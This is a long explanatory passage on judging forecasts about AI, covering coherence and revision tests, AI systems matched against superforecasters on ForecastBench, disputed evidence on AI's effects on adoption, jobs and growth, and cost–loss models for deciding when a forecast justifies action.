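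LEAP's question about how its panel will vote at the end of 2030 is less vulnerable to errors that forecasters share. The panel will vote after seeing five more years of evidence, so a forecaster who knows better than today's panel can still win. Researchers could use the same approach for risk estimates by rewarding people today for predicting what a skilled group will believe in 2035.

### Coherence across dates and events

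Forecasts that contradict each other can't all be right, whatever happens. The probability that an event will happen by 2040 can't be lower than the probability that it will happen by 2030. An event can't be more likely than another event it requires. As in the catastrophe example, a forecast has to equal the average of the forecasts you would make after learning each possible answer to an intermediate question, weighted by the probability of each answer.

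Other tests need an extra assumption. If an event has the same chance f in every period, whatever happened before, then its chance of happening at least once in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T

If an event that hasn't yet happened has a 20% chance of happening in each five-year period, it has a 36% chance of happening within ten years and a 67% chance within 25. Tetlock and colleagues compared this formula with their forecasters' predictions about nuclear weapons and borders. The 10- and 25-year forecasts differed from it by 8 percentage points on average. Adding up the five-year chances fitted slightly worse, with an average difference of 10 points. Most people who gave at least 10% for the first five years raised their probabilities too little to match the formula over the longer periods. The nuclear experts came closest to the formula and were also the most accurate, but they were one small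 group forecasting one subject.

A constant chance per period is a poor assumption for AI. Someone may reasonably think that human-level AI will come either before 2032, while computing power is growing fast, or not for a long time, so their probabilities would rise steeply and then level off. The formula is still useful for questioning a forecast. A person who says 30% by 2030 and 35% by 2050 must believe that the chance per year drops sharply after 2030, and ought to be able to say why.

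A survey's combined forecasts can be inconsistent even when each respondent's answers are consistent. Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers gives a median of 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. These dates are hard to reconcile, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every occupation. The survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both cases. This counts against Sarma and colleagues' explanation that the 69-year gap arises because full automation also requires economic deployment.

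Different respondents answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. But the two medians can't both be good estimates of when machines could do all human work. Sarma and colleagues add that changes in wording move the dates by another 10 to 15 years, even within one definition. A planner therefore already has reason to treat the 2047 date as very rough.

Coherence alone is also a weak reason to trust a forecast. A person who gives AI a 1% chance of ever reaching human level can answer every related question consistently. Forecasters can make incoherent numbers consistent by adjusting whichever one they care about least.

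### Revisions that nobody should be able to predict

A forecast should not drift in a direction that the forecaster could have predicted. Suppose someone says 30% today and thinks that next year they are equally likely to say 30% or 50%. Their average forecast next year is then 40%. But next year's forecast will include everything they know now plus whatever they learn, so if they expect it to be 40% on average, today's forecast should already be 40%. In symbols, if pₜ is the probability at time t, then

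average of pₜ₊₁, given what is known at t = pₜ

Forecasters are making a mistake if their past revisions predict their next one. For example, if a panel updates its probability of some milestone every year and tends to follow one increase with another, it is reacting too slowly to new information, and readers can improve on its forecast. A long run of revisions in one direction doesn't prove this mistake, because several surprises in a row can point the same way.

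The size of the revisions can also show whether forecasters are overreacting to news, even before the outcome is known. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin show that, on average, the squared revisions of a rational forecast add up to the fall in p(1 − p), the uncertainty term from the Brier score, where p is the forecast probability. For a forecast that starts at 30%, this term is 0.21, so the squared revisions should add up to no more than 0.21 on average, even if the question has been settled. If the forecast moves by 10 percentage points every month for three years, they add up to 36 × 0.01, or 0.36. One forecast can exceed the limit by chance, but if many do, the forecasters are overreacting.

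The rule about drift holds for probabilities and average dates, but not for median dates. It also covers the cases in which the event happens, which people forget when they look only at a milestone that is still pending. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in any year, the median date is always between six and seven years away, so each year without the event moves it a year later, even though the forecaster has made no mistake. A constant chance of 3.4% a year would likewise keep the median 20 years away indefinitely, so the pattern that Armstrong and Sotala found isn't irrational in itself. A probability for a fixed date, such as the end of 2030, is easier to test.

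The revisions of AI forecasts look less damning than people often suggest. According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasts of general AI using criteria like those of Metaculus moved from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025, or roughly 2030. On 26 July 2026, the Metaculus median for the first general AI system was October 2032. If the yearly chance was roughly constant, at most about one year of the delay from 2030 to 2032 could come from a year passing without the event. The rest reflects new information, a change of mind or a change in who was forecasting.

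Members of the AI Futures Project have also moved their forecasts both later and earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when he began writing *AI 2027*, 2028 when it appeared in April 2025 and around 2030 by November. In April 2026 the project moved its dates earlier, after concluding that METR's time horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months.

Forecasters seem to have reacted slowly during the long shift towards earlier dates, because anyone who noticed the shift in 2022 could have predicted the next few revisions. But extrapolating it in 2025 would have given the wrong direction for Metaculus and Kokotajlo, whose dates both moved later. There have been too few independent reversals to justify a rule such as "take three years off every new estimate". Sarma and colleagues think the shared shift across surveys, markets and computing-based models strengthens the case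 for earlier dates, but it adds only a little support, since all these forecasters were reacting to the same new AI models.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now make forecasts too, fast enough to answer thousands of questions. The most cited comparison with people is the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench. Half of its yes-or-no questions are about data series, such as share prices and temperatures, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model, but by July 2026 the institute had published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

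The leading system, from Cassi AI, ranked slightly above the superforecasters on market questions. An overall test for a difference in accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, so the results are compatible with equal accuracy but also with a moderate gap in either direction. The institute considers them better evidence of parity than of AI doing better.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, working largely alone and with little chance to update them. AI systems have since answered other questions, and the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in people forecasting better than machines. But the institute confirms that its human forecasts date from 2024 and that the comparison is becoming less reliable. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters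 for autumn 2026.

Access to market prices complicates the comparison further. On market questions, forecasters can see a price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Dominus (2026) recalculated the scores in a forum post, *The Copier Line*, and found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market price. None did clearly better once he allowed for the number of tests. On a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 50, ForecastBench's test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9.

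The superforecasters also saw the market prices, so access to them doesn't explain why AI systems caught up. But with prices available, half the benchmark mostly measures what a forecaster can add to an existing price, and most questions about 2045 have no price to start from. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had settled by August 2026, a small sample for a claim about parity.

Tournaments without this design provide similar but less rigorous evidence. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that AI systems trailed Metaculus's professional forecasters in four successive quarterly contests up to mid-2025. The newsletter Telling the Future reports that a year later, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the ongoing Metaculus Cup. The newsletter's author, who works with one of the AI forecasting companies, compares these successes to exhibition results.

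ForecastBench's main limitation for long-range forecasts is lead time. Its questions have leads from a week to ten years, but Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that those settled so far are mostly the shortest. Evidence that models match superforecasters over weeks or months doesn't establish that they would over ten years, just as superforecasters' short-range records don't establish their own accuracy over ten years.

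There is particular reason to doubt AI forecasts of AI progress. The blog Astral Codex Ten reports that earlier in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Whether AI has solved one still depends on the Navier–Stokes proof. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told the blog that asking a model to assume fast progress doesn't help, because the model raises all its AI-related probabilities without working out what fast progress would lead to. A direct test would be to give historical questions to a model with no information about later events, but the leakage described earlier makes such a model hard to build.

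AI systems are more immediately useful for the partial checks. A person soon tires of giving probabilities for 200 linked events, but a model can do it every week, so researchers can find contradictions and measure drift with much more data. The model would need to answer each question without access to its earlier answers, because otherwise it can make the new ones match. Using models as the other group in reciprocal scoring is riskier because different companies' models learn from much of the same text, so their agreement about 2045 could easily be a shared error.

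## Forecasts of effects on work, the economy and society

METR can test a model and publish its time horizon, but no organisation can measure AI's effect on employment as directly. People can therefore still dispute forecasts of social effects long after the forecast dates have passed. They may disagree about what happened, whether AI caused it, or whether anyone made a forecast at all.

### A new question and many more AI users

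Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau surveys firms about their use of AI. Until November 2025 it asked whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". It then broadened the question to any business function, which adds uses such as marketing and accounting. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that the share of firms answering "yes" jumped from about 10% to 17%. By the end of 2025 it was about 18%, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026).

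Suppose someone had forecast in early 2025 that at least 15% of US firms would be using AI by the end of the year. The forecast would have come true under the new question but almost certainly failed under the old one. The figure from the old question had grown by 68% in the year to September 2025, and at that rate it would not have reached 15% until about July 2026.

No single multiplier converts old values into new ones. Changing the question raised reported AI use by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. European data don't provide a reliable conversion either. About five times as many European firms use AI for any purpose as use it for production. The St. Louis Fed calculates that this ratio would have predicted about 45% for the United States in October 2025, but the new question gave 17%. Part of the remaining gap may arise because the European survey lists eight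 specific technologies, which probably reminds firms of uses they would otherwise forget.

The figure also depends on who is being counted. These estimates all date from around the end of 2025:

| What the survey counts | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 18% |
| The same, with firms weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI in their jobs | 41% |
| Workers whose firm uses language models | 54% |
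| Workers whose firm uses any AI | 78% |

The employment-weighted 32% is from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), and the other figures are from Allen. "Half of American business will use AI by 2027" could therefore be true already or still far off, depending on the measure. A question on Good Judgment Open, a forecasting platform, avoids this ambiguity by specifying its source, an index from the payments company Ramp. The index was already at 40.1% in April 2025, when the Census figure was below 10%.

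Firms have forecast their own AI adoption fairly well when the survey question stayed the same. At the start of 2025, about 9% expected to be using AI within six months, and Allen finds that adoption at the end of June roughly matched this. Around the start of 2026, 22% expected to be using it within six months. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts actual use at 17% to 20% from December to early May, before most of those six-month periods had ended. But matching totals don't prove that individual firms forecast well, because firms that dropped their plans can offset others that adopted AI unexpectedly.

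### Young workers and the choice of a cause

People may agree on a number but dispute its cause. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses US payroll records to track employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could affect. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap.

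The researchers call these results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. The evidence for AI as a cause is that the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and that the gap kept widening after interest rates had peaked. But the estimate for the most exposed group falls from 18% to 9% when the researchers adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation. The gap between 2022 and 2024 is also much smaller in a national survey, at about 2 percentage points with an interval that includes zero, compared with 13 in the payroll data.

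In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that remote work explains more of the decline in junior hiring than AI does. Managers find it harder to supervise and train beginners from a distance, so firms may prefer experienced people. The jobs that can be done from home are largely those that AI can affect (the rank correlation between the two kinds of exposure is 0.77).

A correlation that high can easily mislead. Suppose a given increase in remote-work exposure lowers the junior share of new hires by 5 percentage points, and AI has no effect. A study of AI exposure alone would still show a fall of about 3.9 points (0.77 × 5). If AI were the real cause, a study of remote work alone would wrongly suggest that remote work was.

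Lambert and Schindler therefore estimated both effects together, using 243 million new hires in four countries. The remote-work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method as closely as they could to their payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a decline. The disagreement could come from the teams' different data sources or from their definitions of "junior", which one team bases on the seniority of the role and the other on age.

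Evidence from elsewhere doesn't settle whether AI is reducing young people's employment. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that Germany's ifo Institute found a 14% fall in full-time employment among people aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed occupations. Eurofound, an EU agency, found no disproportionate effect on young people across the EU, but it looked mainly at ages 15 to 29 and grouped occupations by actual AI use. In the United States, *AI, work from home, and the young-graduate job market* (Tedeschi, 2026) notes that employment rates have fallen slightly more since 2019 for young non-graduates than for young graduates, although non-graduates are less likely to have jobs exposed to AI.

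There may be no single correct way to divide a decline in hiring among its causes. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that junior hiring started to decline in early 2022, before ChatGPT, but suggests that remote work made office tasks easier to hand to AI. Suppose a firm would hire 100 juniors with neither remote work nor AI, 97 with either one alone and 85 with both. Removing AI would restore 12 of the 15 lost jobs, and so would removing remote work, so 80% of the decline could be attributed to each.

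A forecaster who expects AI to reduce entry-level employment should therefore write two forecasts. The first gives employment for a named age group and set of occupations in a named data source, so anyone can check it. The second is about how much of the change AI caused, and needs a study design and a research team chosen in advance. Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025, so even if their explanation is entirely correct, it wouldn't rule out a large AI effect by 2030.

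### Forty-seven per cent of jobs

The most famous number about automation and work comes from *The Future of Employment*, which first appeared in 2013. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation, but they did not forecast a date by which those jobs would be automated. They and other researchers judged whether machines could do each of 70 occupations. A statistical model trained on those judgements gave 702 occupations a probability of being automatable. The 47% is the share of workers in occupations with a probability above 70%.

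Frey and Osborne wrote that these jobs might be automatable over an unspecified period, perhaps a decade or two, and said they weren't estimating how many jobs would disappear. People have nevertheless mistakenly graded the number as a prediction of 47% unemployment or job losses, which makes it look absurd. An occupation can be automatable and still employ people because machines cost more than workers, customers prefer a person or the law requires one.

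The 47% is the share of workers in occupations rated high risk, which can differ from the expected share of automatable jobs. If two occupations have 1,000 workers each and probabilities of 71% and 69%, only the first counts as high risk, so the headline figure is 50%, although the expected share is 70%. Researchers could check whether employment grew more slowly in the occupations that ranked higher, but that would test only the ranking, not the 47%. A checkable version would take a sample of the occupations and state the year by which a machine will do each one's tasks as well as a worker and at no greater cost.

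### Radiologists after 2016

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, came closer to making a real forecast in 2016. He said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because AI would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. His statement combined a forecast of AI's capability with advice that makes sense only if better AI reduces the demand for radiologists.

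Employment of radiologists did not fall. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, had over 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. In a 2025 article for Works in Progress, Deena Mousa reported that US radiology training programmes had offered a record 1,208 places that year, and that average pay was 48% higher than in 2015. By then hospitals could choose from hundreds of approved AI products for reading scans. Hinton told the Times that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

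Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI halved that time, it would save 18% of their working day, and each radiologist could handle about 1.22 times as many patients (1 / 0.82). The number of radiologists would fall only if demand for scans grew by less than 22%, and faster and cheaper scans tend to increase demand. A forecaster could therefore have been entirely right about the software but wrong about jobs, so evaluators should grade the two claims separately.

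### Growth under slow, moderate and rapid progress

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked for forecasts of capability and effect separately. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents read three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by 2030:

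- under slow progress, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day
- under moderate progress, it can do nearly all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can
- under rapid progress, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks

The scenarios describe what AI can do, and firms might be slow to adopt it. As in the LEAP survey, a panel decides which scenario fits best. Economists on average gave slow progress a 38.6% chance, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. Superforecasters gave rapid progress a 12.6% chance, and the public 18.1%.

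The table shows the median forecasts for yearly growth in US gross domestic product (GDP):

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, if rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* reads the survey's charts as showing practically no extra growth over the next five years under slow progress and 0.1 to 0.2 points under moderate progress. Those readings are plausible. If economists expect 2.6% under moderate progress and 3.3% under rapid progress, their overall 2.5% implies about 2.1% under slow progress. (The calculation is rough, because medians don't have to average out as means do.)

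Economists expect larger changes in the share of adults in the labour force, which was 62.6% in 2025. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* gives their median forecasts for 2050 as 59.2% under slow AI progress, 57.0% under moderate progress and 55.0% under rapid progress. They attribute about half of the fall under rapid progress to AI, and an ageing population accounts for some of the rest.

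Forecasts vary widely within each group, which the medians do not show. Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they differ on how very capable AI would affect it, and less because they differ on how fast AI will improve. If so, better benchmark forecasts would resolve only the smaller part of the disagreement. These findings call for some caution because only about 3% of the experts contacted completed the survey. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers weighted the responses to correct for this.

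### Scoring when only one scenario happens

In 2030 the panel will choose the scenario that occurred, and nobody will observe growth under the other two. The fair procedure is to score the scenario probabilities and the growth forecast for the chosen scenario, and to void the other growth forecasts. Prediction markets similarly refund conditional bets when the condition isn't met.

Take two invented forecasters:

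| Scenario | Cautious: chance of scenario | Cautious: chance of 3% growth if it occurs | Bold: chance of scenario | Bold: chance of 3% growth if it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 40% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Moderate | 50% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Rapid | 10% | 60% | 40% | 90% |

Suppose the panel chooses "moderate" and growth stays below 3%. Cautious gets a logarithmic score of −ln(0.5) = 0.69 for the scenario and −ln(0.8) = 0.22 for growth, which total 0.92 when added before rounding. Bold gets 0.92 and 0.36, which total 1.27. Cautious has the lower, and so better, score on both parts. But this result doesn't test whether 60% or 90% was the better forecast for rapid progress, which is probably the disagreement people care about most.

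The economists' probabilities imply an 86% chance that their forecasts for rapid progress will never be scored. The survey asked for 10th and 90th percentiles only for the overall and rapid-progress forecasts. If moderate progress occurs, as economists think most likely, researchers can score the medians for that scenario but will have no ranges for it to test. One remedy is to ask the same conditional question about many industries or countries, so that the condition is met in some of them.

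The panel should also judge capability without considering the economic figures, as far as possible. If its members choose "rapid" partly because the economy is booming, a forecast of high growth under rapid progress comes true almost by definition.

### A conditional probability is not an effect

A forecast that growth will probably be high if AI progress is rapid can be correct even if rapid progress doesn't cause high growth. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, voters may elect the opposition because the economy is already weak, so an opposition victory can predict a weak economy without causing one.

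The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose AI has no effect on growth, and there is a 50% chance of an investment boom. With a boom, rapid AI progress has a 40% chance and high growth a 50% chance. Without one, each has a 10% chance.

Rapid progress then happens 25% of the time (0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10%), and four-fifths of those cases occur during a boom. The chance of high growth is 42% with rapid progress (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%) and 26% without it. Both conditional forecasts are correct, but the 16-point gap between them comes entirely from the boom. Finding the effect of AI requires comparing cases with the same investment conditions. The chance of high growth is 50% with a boom and 10% without one, whether or not AI progress is rapid.

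This confusion does the most harm in policy forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey, economists expect job retraining to raise labour force participation by 1 percentage point by 2030 if AI progress is rapid. They give the policy a 10% chance of being adopted. Even if AI progress were rapid and the policy were adopted, nobody could observe what participation would have been without it. If a government introduced retraining in randomly chosen regions first, it could compare them with the rest, and forecasters could predict the difference.

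Forecasting ability is easier to test in games. The institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows. Skill at predicting effects in a game may not carry over to labour markets, but the test would at least show whether a forecaster can tell a cause from a correlation.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

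Forecasts of social effects are usually about outcomes that depend partly on how people respond, which makes them hard to verify. Similarly, if climate centres verified their forecasts against the harvest instead of the rainfall, a good drought warning could look wrong because farmers had planted a hardier crop.

Suppose an institute correctly estimates a 70% chance that employment of young people in call centres will fall by at least 30% within two years if the government does nothing. It also estimates that subsidised apprenticeships would reduce the chance to 20%. The newspapers report only the 70% figure. The government reads the forecast and pays for the apprenticeships, and employment falls by 12%.

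The institute's 70% forecast applied only if the government did nothing, so it should be void. Its forecast for the situation that actually occurred was 20%, which gets a Brier score of 0.04. A careless grader would score the 70% instead and give the institute 0.49. A sceptic who put the chance at 10%, with or without apprenticeships, gets 0.01.

The outcome is weak evidence about who understood the problem. Once the government had acted, the chance of avoiding the large fall was 80% under the institute's forecast and 90% under the sceptic's. A reader who had trusted the two equally should now favour the sceptic by only 53% to 47%. If the government had done nothing and the fall still hadn't happened, the probabilities would have been 30% and 90%, and the reader should have favoured the sceptic by 75% to 25%.

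Publishing a single overall probability doesn't solve the problem, because the number affects the response. Imagine that the chance of government action always equals the published probability, q. The chance of a large fall is then

(1 − q) × 70% + q × 20% = 70% − 0.5q

If the institute publishes 70%, the true chance becomes 35%. The forecast is calibrated only if the institute publishes about 47%, because the true chance then also becomes about 47%. But a 47% forecast would lead to action less often than a 70% one, so a forecaster rewarded only for accuracy might give too weak a warning.

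It is better to publish two forecasts, one that assumes action and one that assumes none, and to define precisely what counts as action. If some regions adopt apprenticeships and others don't, both forecasts can be scored, although the regions that act may be the ones that expect the worst losses.

Forecasts can also bring about what they predict. Employers who read that AI will soon replace junior staff may stop hiring them before any AI system can do their work. The forecast of fewer junior jobs would then come true and count as a success in the archive, even if its claim about AI was wrong.

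## Deciding whether a forecast is good enough to act on

A forecast can justify action by one person and not by another, because people differ in what protection costs them and in what they could lose without it. Meteorologists have used a simple model of this choice, the cost–loss model, since the early twentieth century.

### When to pay for protection

Suppose a farmer can pay 20 to irrigate before a season that may turn out dry. Without irrigation, a dry season costs 100. If its probability is p, irrigating costs 20 whatever happens, and not irrigating costs 100p on average. The farmer should therefore irrigate when 100p is more than 20, or when p is above 20%. For any cost C and loss L, the rule is

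act when p > C / L

Richardson derives this rule in *Predictability and economic value* and collects ratios of C to L from studies of real users. The ratio was 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft and about 0.125 for gritting winter roads. These users should act on small probabilities, so they need a forecaster whose 5% forecasts are accurate, and a good record on 70% forecasts helps them little.

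L is only the part of the loss that the action prevents. If irrigation saves only half the crop, the farmer's threshold is 20/50, or 40%. Precautions against AI rarely prevent all of the harm, so dividing their cost by the whole loss would make them look better than they are. But someone who would be ruined by the loss may reasonably act at a probability below C/L.

The threshold also depends on who bears the loss. Suppose a safeguard costs an AI company 20 and prevents a loss of 100, of which the company would bear 25. The company's threshold is 80% (20/25) and the public's is 20% (20/100), so a forecast of 50% justifies the safeguard for the public but not for the company. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that preparation for AI failures has this structure, with benefits spread across society and costs concentrated on those who slow down or pay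 for standby capacity.

### What a forecast is worth to one user

Relative economic value measures how much a forecast saves a particular user, as a share of what a perfect forecast would save:

value = (expense without the forecast − expense with it) / (expense without the forecast − expense with a perfect forecast)

Suppose one season in four is dry (a base rate of 25%), and a centre issues warnings of dry seasons. The hit rate is the share of dry seasons that it warned about, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other seasons for which it issued a warning. With a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2, 100 seasons contain 20 hits, 5 misses and 15 false alarms. A farmer who follows the warnings irrigates 35 times and loses five crops. At 20 per irrigation and 100 per lost crop, that costs 1,200, or 12 a season.

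| What the farmer does | Average expense per season |
|---|---|
| Never irrigates | 25 |
| Always irrigates | 20 |
| Follows warnings with a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2 | 12 |
| Follows warnings with a hit rate of 0.2 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05 | 21.75 |
| Irrigates only before dry seasons (a perfect forecast) | 5 |

Without a forecast, the farmer's cheapest policy is to irrigate every year, for 20. The first set of warnings therefore has a value of (20 − 12)/(20 − 5), or 0.53. The second has a value of (20 − 21.75)/(20 − 5), or −0.12, so the farmer would be better off without it. In symbols, with r for C/L, b for the base rate, H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate,

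value = [min(r, b) − F(1 − b)r + Hb(1 − r) − b] / [min(r, b) − br]

The second set of warnings is worse because 22% of the seasons without a warning are dry, compared with 8% under the first set. The share of false alarms is the same, since a dry season follows 57% of warnings in both sets. Because 22% is above the farmer's threshold of 20%, irrigating is worth the money under the second set even when the centre issues no warning.

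A yes-or-no warning therefore has value only for users whose threshold lies between the event's probability without a warning and its probability with one, here 8% and 57% for the better set. A user with a ratio of 0.05 should protect every time, and one with a ratio of 0.6 should never protect. Richardson found a similar pattern in ECMWF forecasts of rain five days ahead, each made from a single model run. Users with a ratio of about 0.3 got up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast, while those below 0.2 or above 0.6 got nothing. Probabilities from many model runs helped a much wider range of users, because each could choose a suitable threshold. Converting a single forecast into probabilities afterwards doesn't always achieve this, as NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* reports for users with one particular ratio.

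AI forecasters have issued too few warnings of the same kind for anyone to estimate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate. The calculation is still useful because it shows what to ask about a warning system. People usually ask how many of its warnings came true, but they also need to know how often the event happened without a warning.

### When a calibration error changes the decision

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance to events that happen 40% of the time, and a user without protection loses 100 when one happens. If protection costs 20, the user should buy it at either probability, and if it costs 80, the user shouldn't buy it at either, so the error costs nothing in these cases. But a user whose protection costs 50 will buy it because of the 60% forecast, when going without would cost only 40 on average, so the error costs this user an average of 10 per forecast.

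A calibration error therefore matters only to users whose threshold for acting lies between the stated probability and the true one. The superforecasters' 2.3% and the specialists' 8.6% for Olympiad gold would have led someone with a threshold of 5% to different decisions, but not someone with a threshold of 20%.

If users' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average loss from the error is half the squared gap between the two probabilities, times L. Here that is 0.5 × 0.2² × 100, or 2. Stating 60% instead of 40% worsens the expected Brier score by the same squared gap. Richardson explains that the Brier skill score equals a forecast's overall value to a group of users with evenly spread thresholds. Real thresholds seem to cluster at low values, so a good Brier score is weaker evidence that a forecast will help its actual users.

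Users can correct for a known error by changing the probability at which they act. CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, cautions that they may still get less than the forecast's potential value if conditions change or they chose the threshold from too few cases. Suppose events that a forecaster gave a 30% chance have happened 10% of the time, so a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.2 has learned to ignore 30% forecasts. If the process changes and these events now happen 40% of the time, ignoring the forecasts costs the user 20 each time on average (40 − 20).

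### Turning forecast errors into lost time

Many decisions about AI are about when to start preparing, so the useful measure of error is time. Suppose a forecast says that AI systems will reach a 40-hour time horizon in 14 months, and horizons double every four months. If the horizon in 14 months turns out to be 80 hours, the forecast was one doubling too low. Systems reached 40 hours four months earlier, so anyone relying on the forecast had ten months of warning instead of 14:

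warning time lost = error in doublings × doubling time

The 207-day trend tested earlier was too low by 1.0, 1.1 and 1.9 doublings for three successive models. With a doubling time of four months, those errors equal four months, about four and a half months and nearly eight months.

If a forecast gets the growth rate wrong, the error in its predicted arrival date is larger for capabilities that are more doublings away. A capability three doublings away arrives in 21 months if horizons double every seven months, but in 12 if they double every four, which is nine months early. A capability six doublings away arrives in 24 months instead of 42, which is 18 months early.

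The loss matters only if preparation takes long enough. A bank that needs 12 months to replace vulnerable software might plan to start in two months and finish just as the 40-hour systems arrive, 14 months from now. If they arrive in ten months instead, the bank finishes four months late. Starting immediately would still leave it two months late, but a smaller measure that takes eight months, such as restricting access to the old software, would be ready in time. *Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez et al., 2015) describes a method humanitarian organisations can use for this kind of choice. It matches actions to the time a warning allows and to the risk of acting in vain.

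The costs of finishing early and late also determine which percentile of a forecast to use. If each month late costs the bank nine times as much as each month early, it should accept a 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, chance of being late, and so aim to finish by the 10th percentile of the arrival date. The median, which most AI surveys report, suits only someone for whom a month late costs the same as a month early.

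### How much evidence to ask for

A reversible action does less harm if it turns out to be a mistake, so it takes less evidence to justify. If the farmer could return unused irrigation equipment for half its price, buying it for a season that turned out wet would cost 10 instead of 20. The table applies the same idea to evidence about the forecast, and its exact numbers are matters of judgement.

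| Evidence | Cheap and reversible action | Costly action | Irreversible action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled record at the relevant lead time | None, provided the forecast is written so that others can check it | At least ten outcomes, from two or more separate periods | Dozens of roughly independent outcomes |
| Skill over a continued trend | A comparison of the forecast with the trend | Better than the trend in a rolling test | Better than the trend in live forecasts |
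| Interval coverage | A stated range | At least six in ten outcomes inside the 80% ranges | Close to 80%, in each subject separately |
| Performance across a past regime change | None | A hindcast through one change, without leakage | Live forecasts issued before a change, with the size of the misses |
| Independent grading | None | Published forecasts and data, so that others can regrade them | A grader with no stake in the forecast or the measuring instrument |

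Writing a contingency plan belongs in the first column, and building a data centre or rewriting a university course belongs in the second. Closing a country's training programmes for a profession comes close to the third, because the teachers leave. The 2016 advice to stop training radiologists had none of the evidence listed in the third column.

Some of this is available for AI forecasts at short lead times. The AI Digest survey provides settled outcomes and interval coverage for one-year forecasts, but only for a single year. The 2022 tournament provides some outcomes at three years, but its participants' median forecast has not been shown to be more accurate than assuming the trend would continue. Forecasts of general AI in the 2030s or 2040s have no record of settled outcomes, so only the partial checks that don't need an outcome are available.

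The record across regime changes is equally thin, because tests of how methods coped with the faster growth since 2024 mostly suffer from leakage.

Independent grading is rare too. The Forecasting Research Institute graded its own tournament, and the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario. Both published enough detail for others to check, which meets the standard for a costly decision but not for an irreversible one. The benchmarks and leaderboards used to measure progress also need to be independent of the companies whose models they test. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, and that the contributing mathematicians learned this only when OpenAI announced o3's results. Meta submitted a specially tuned version of a model to a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' preferences.

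Among the signals that planners use, Sarma and colleagues rate the robustness of trends in computing power, capital investment and the general shift towards earlier dates as high, the continuation of scaling laws as medium, and specific dates and economic forecasts as low. The ratings describe how consistent and independent the signals are, not how accurately they predict a date. They therefore give more support to preparing for early AGI as one possibility than to planning around 2032.

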